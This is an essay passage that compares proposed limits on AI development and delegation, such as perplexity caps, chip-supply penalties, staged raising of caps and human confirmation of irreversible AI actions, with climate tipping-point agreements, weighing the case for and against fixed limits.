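Experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that people cooperate well to avoid a known threshold and poorly when its location is uncertain. An agreed perplexity limit would be known exactly, but unlike crossing a climate tipping point, crossing it would not by itself cause any loss, so the agreement would have to include a penalty. For example, if governments cut off the chip supply of any developer that passed the limit, developers would have a reason not to cross it, even though the number is arbitrary.

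Such an agreement would be easier to reach than a climate treaty in one respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models. At COP31 a group of countries could block the overall pact, and even a successful pact would have needed millions of households and firms to change what they burn. Limits on delegation would not have this advantage, since every hospital, bank and ministry decides for itself what to delegate. The incentive to break an agreement may also be stronger in AI. A developer that trains a much better model might gain a lasting lead over its rivals, whereas a country gains no such lead by burning more coal for a year.

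AI also changes too fast for a review every five years, like the one under the Paris Agreement, which would miss several generations of models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of AI abilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

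However, a limit on AI development can still work if it is imposed late. Carbon dioxide already in the air keeps the planet warm after emissions stop, but a model stops improving when its developers stop training it. Capability limits therefore need a smaller margin for delayed effects than temperature targets do, at least for models that have not been released for download.

AI limits need some margin for progress made during a pause. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that companies under a cap on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train, then apply all those improvements at once when the cap rose. The resulting jump in capability would resemble termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if people suddenly stopped cooling the planet artificially. Raising the limit in small steps, with a test after each, would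 reduce this danger.

### The case against fixed limits

Limits may be set before anyone knows what to limit. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The 10²⁶ figure went out of date within about three years. A treaty based on perplexity might go out of date faster, and treaties are much harder to amend than a company's release plan.

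Delaying AI also harms people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman themselves call it imperative to keep building smarter AI for scientific research, finding treatments and defending against cyberattacks. They add that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A cap could weaken that competition by protecting whichever companies had already reached it, and those companies would be helping to write the rules. Developers that hold back alone also suffer for it, as OpenAI says it did in September.

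The climate record only weakly answers the first objection. Estimates of several climate thresholds fell as evidence improved, so early limits turned out to be too lax, but fears about a new technology can prove exaggerated. A better answer is to tie a limit to something people expect to learn. In the wetland example, waiting was worthwhile only because a flood study was coming. Pachocki's version does this, because developers would wait for a specific advance in monitoring. But if that advance didn't come for years, they would have to choose between halting indefinitely and going ahead without it.

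Limits on delegation are harder to criticize as premature, since they don't depend on predicting what the next model can do. But a person who must approve every irreversible step will sometimes be slower and make worse decisions than the software, and in a cyberattack or a power grid failure, a few minutes can matter. A grid operator could let AI disconnect a district on its own and require a person to confirm within the hour. Confirming afterward is reasonable there because engineers can reconnect the district, but it would make no sense for firing a missile, which can't be undone.
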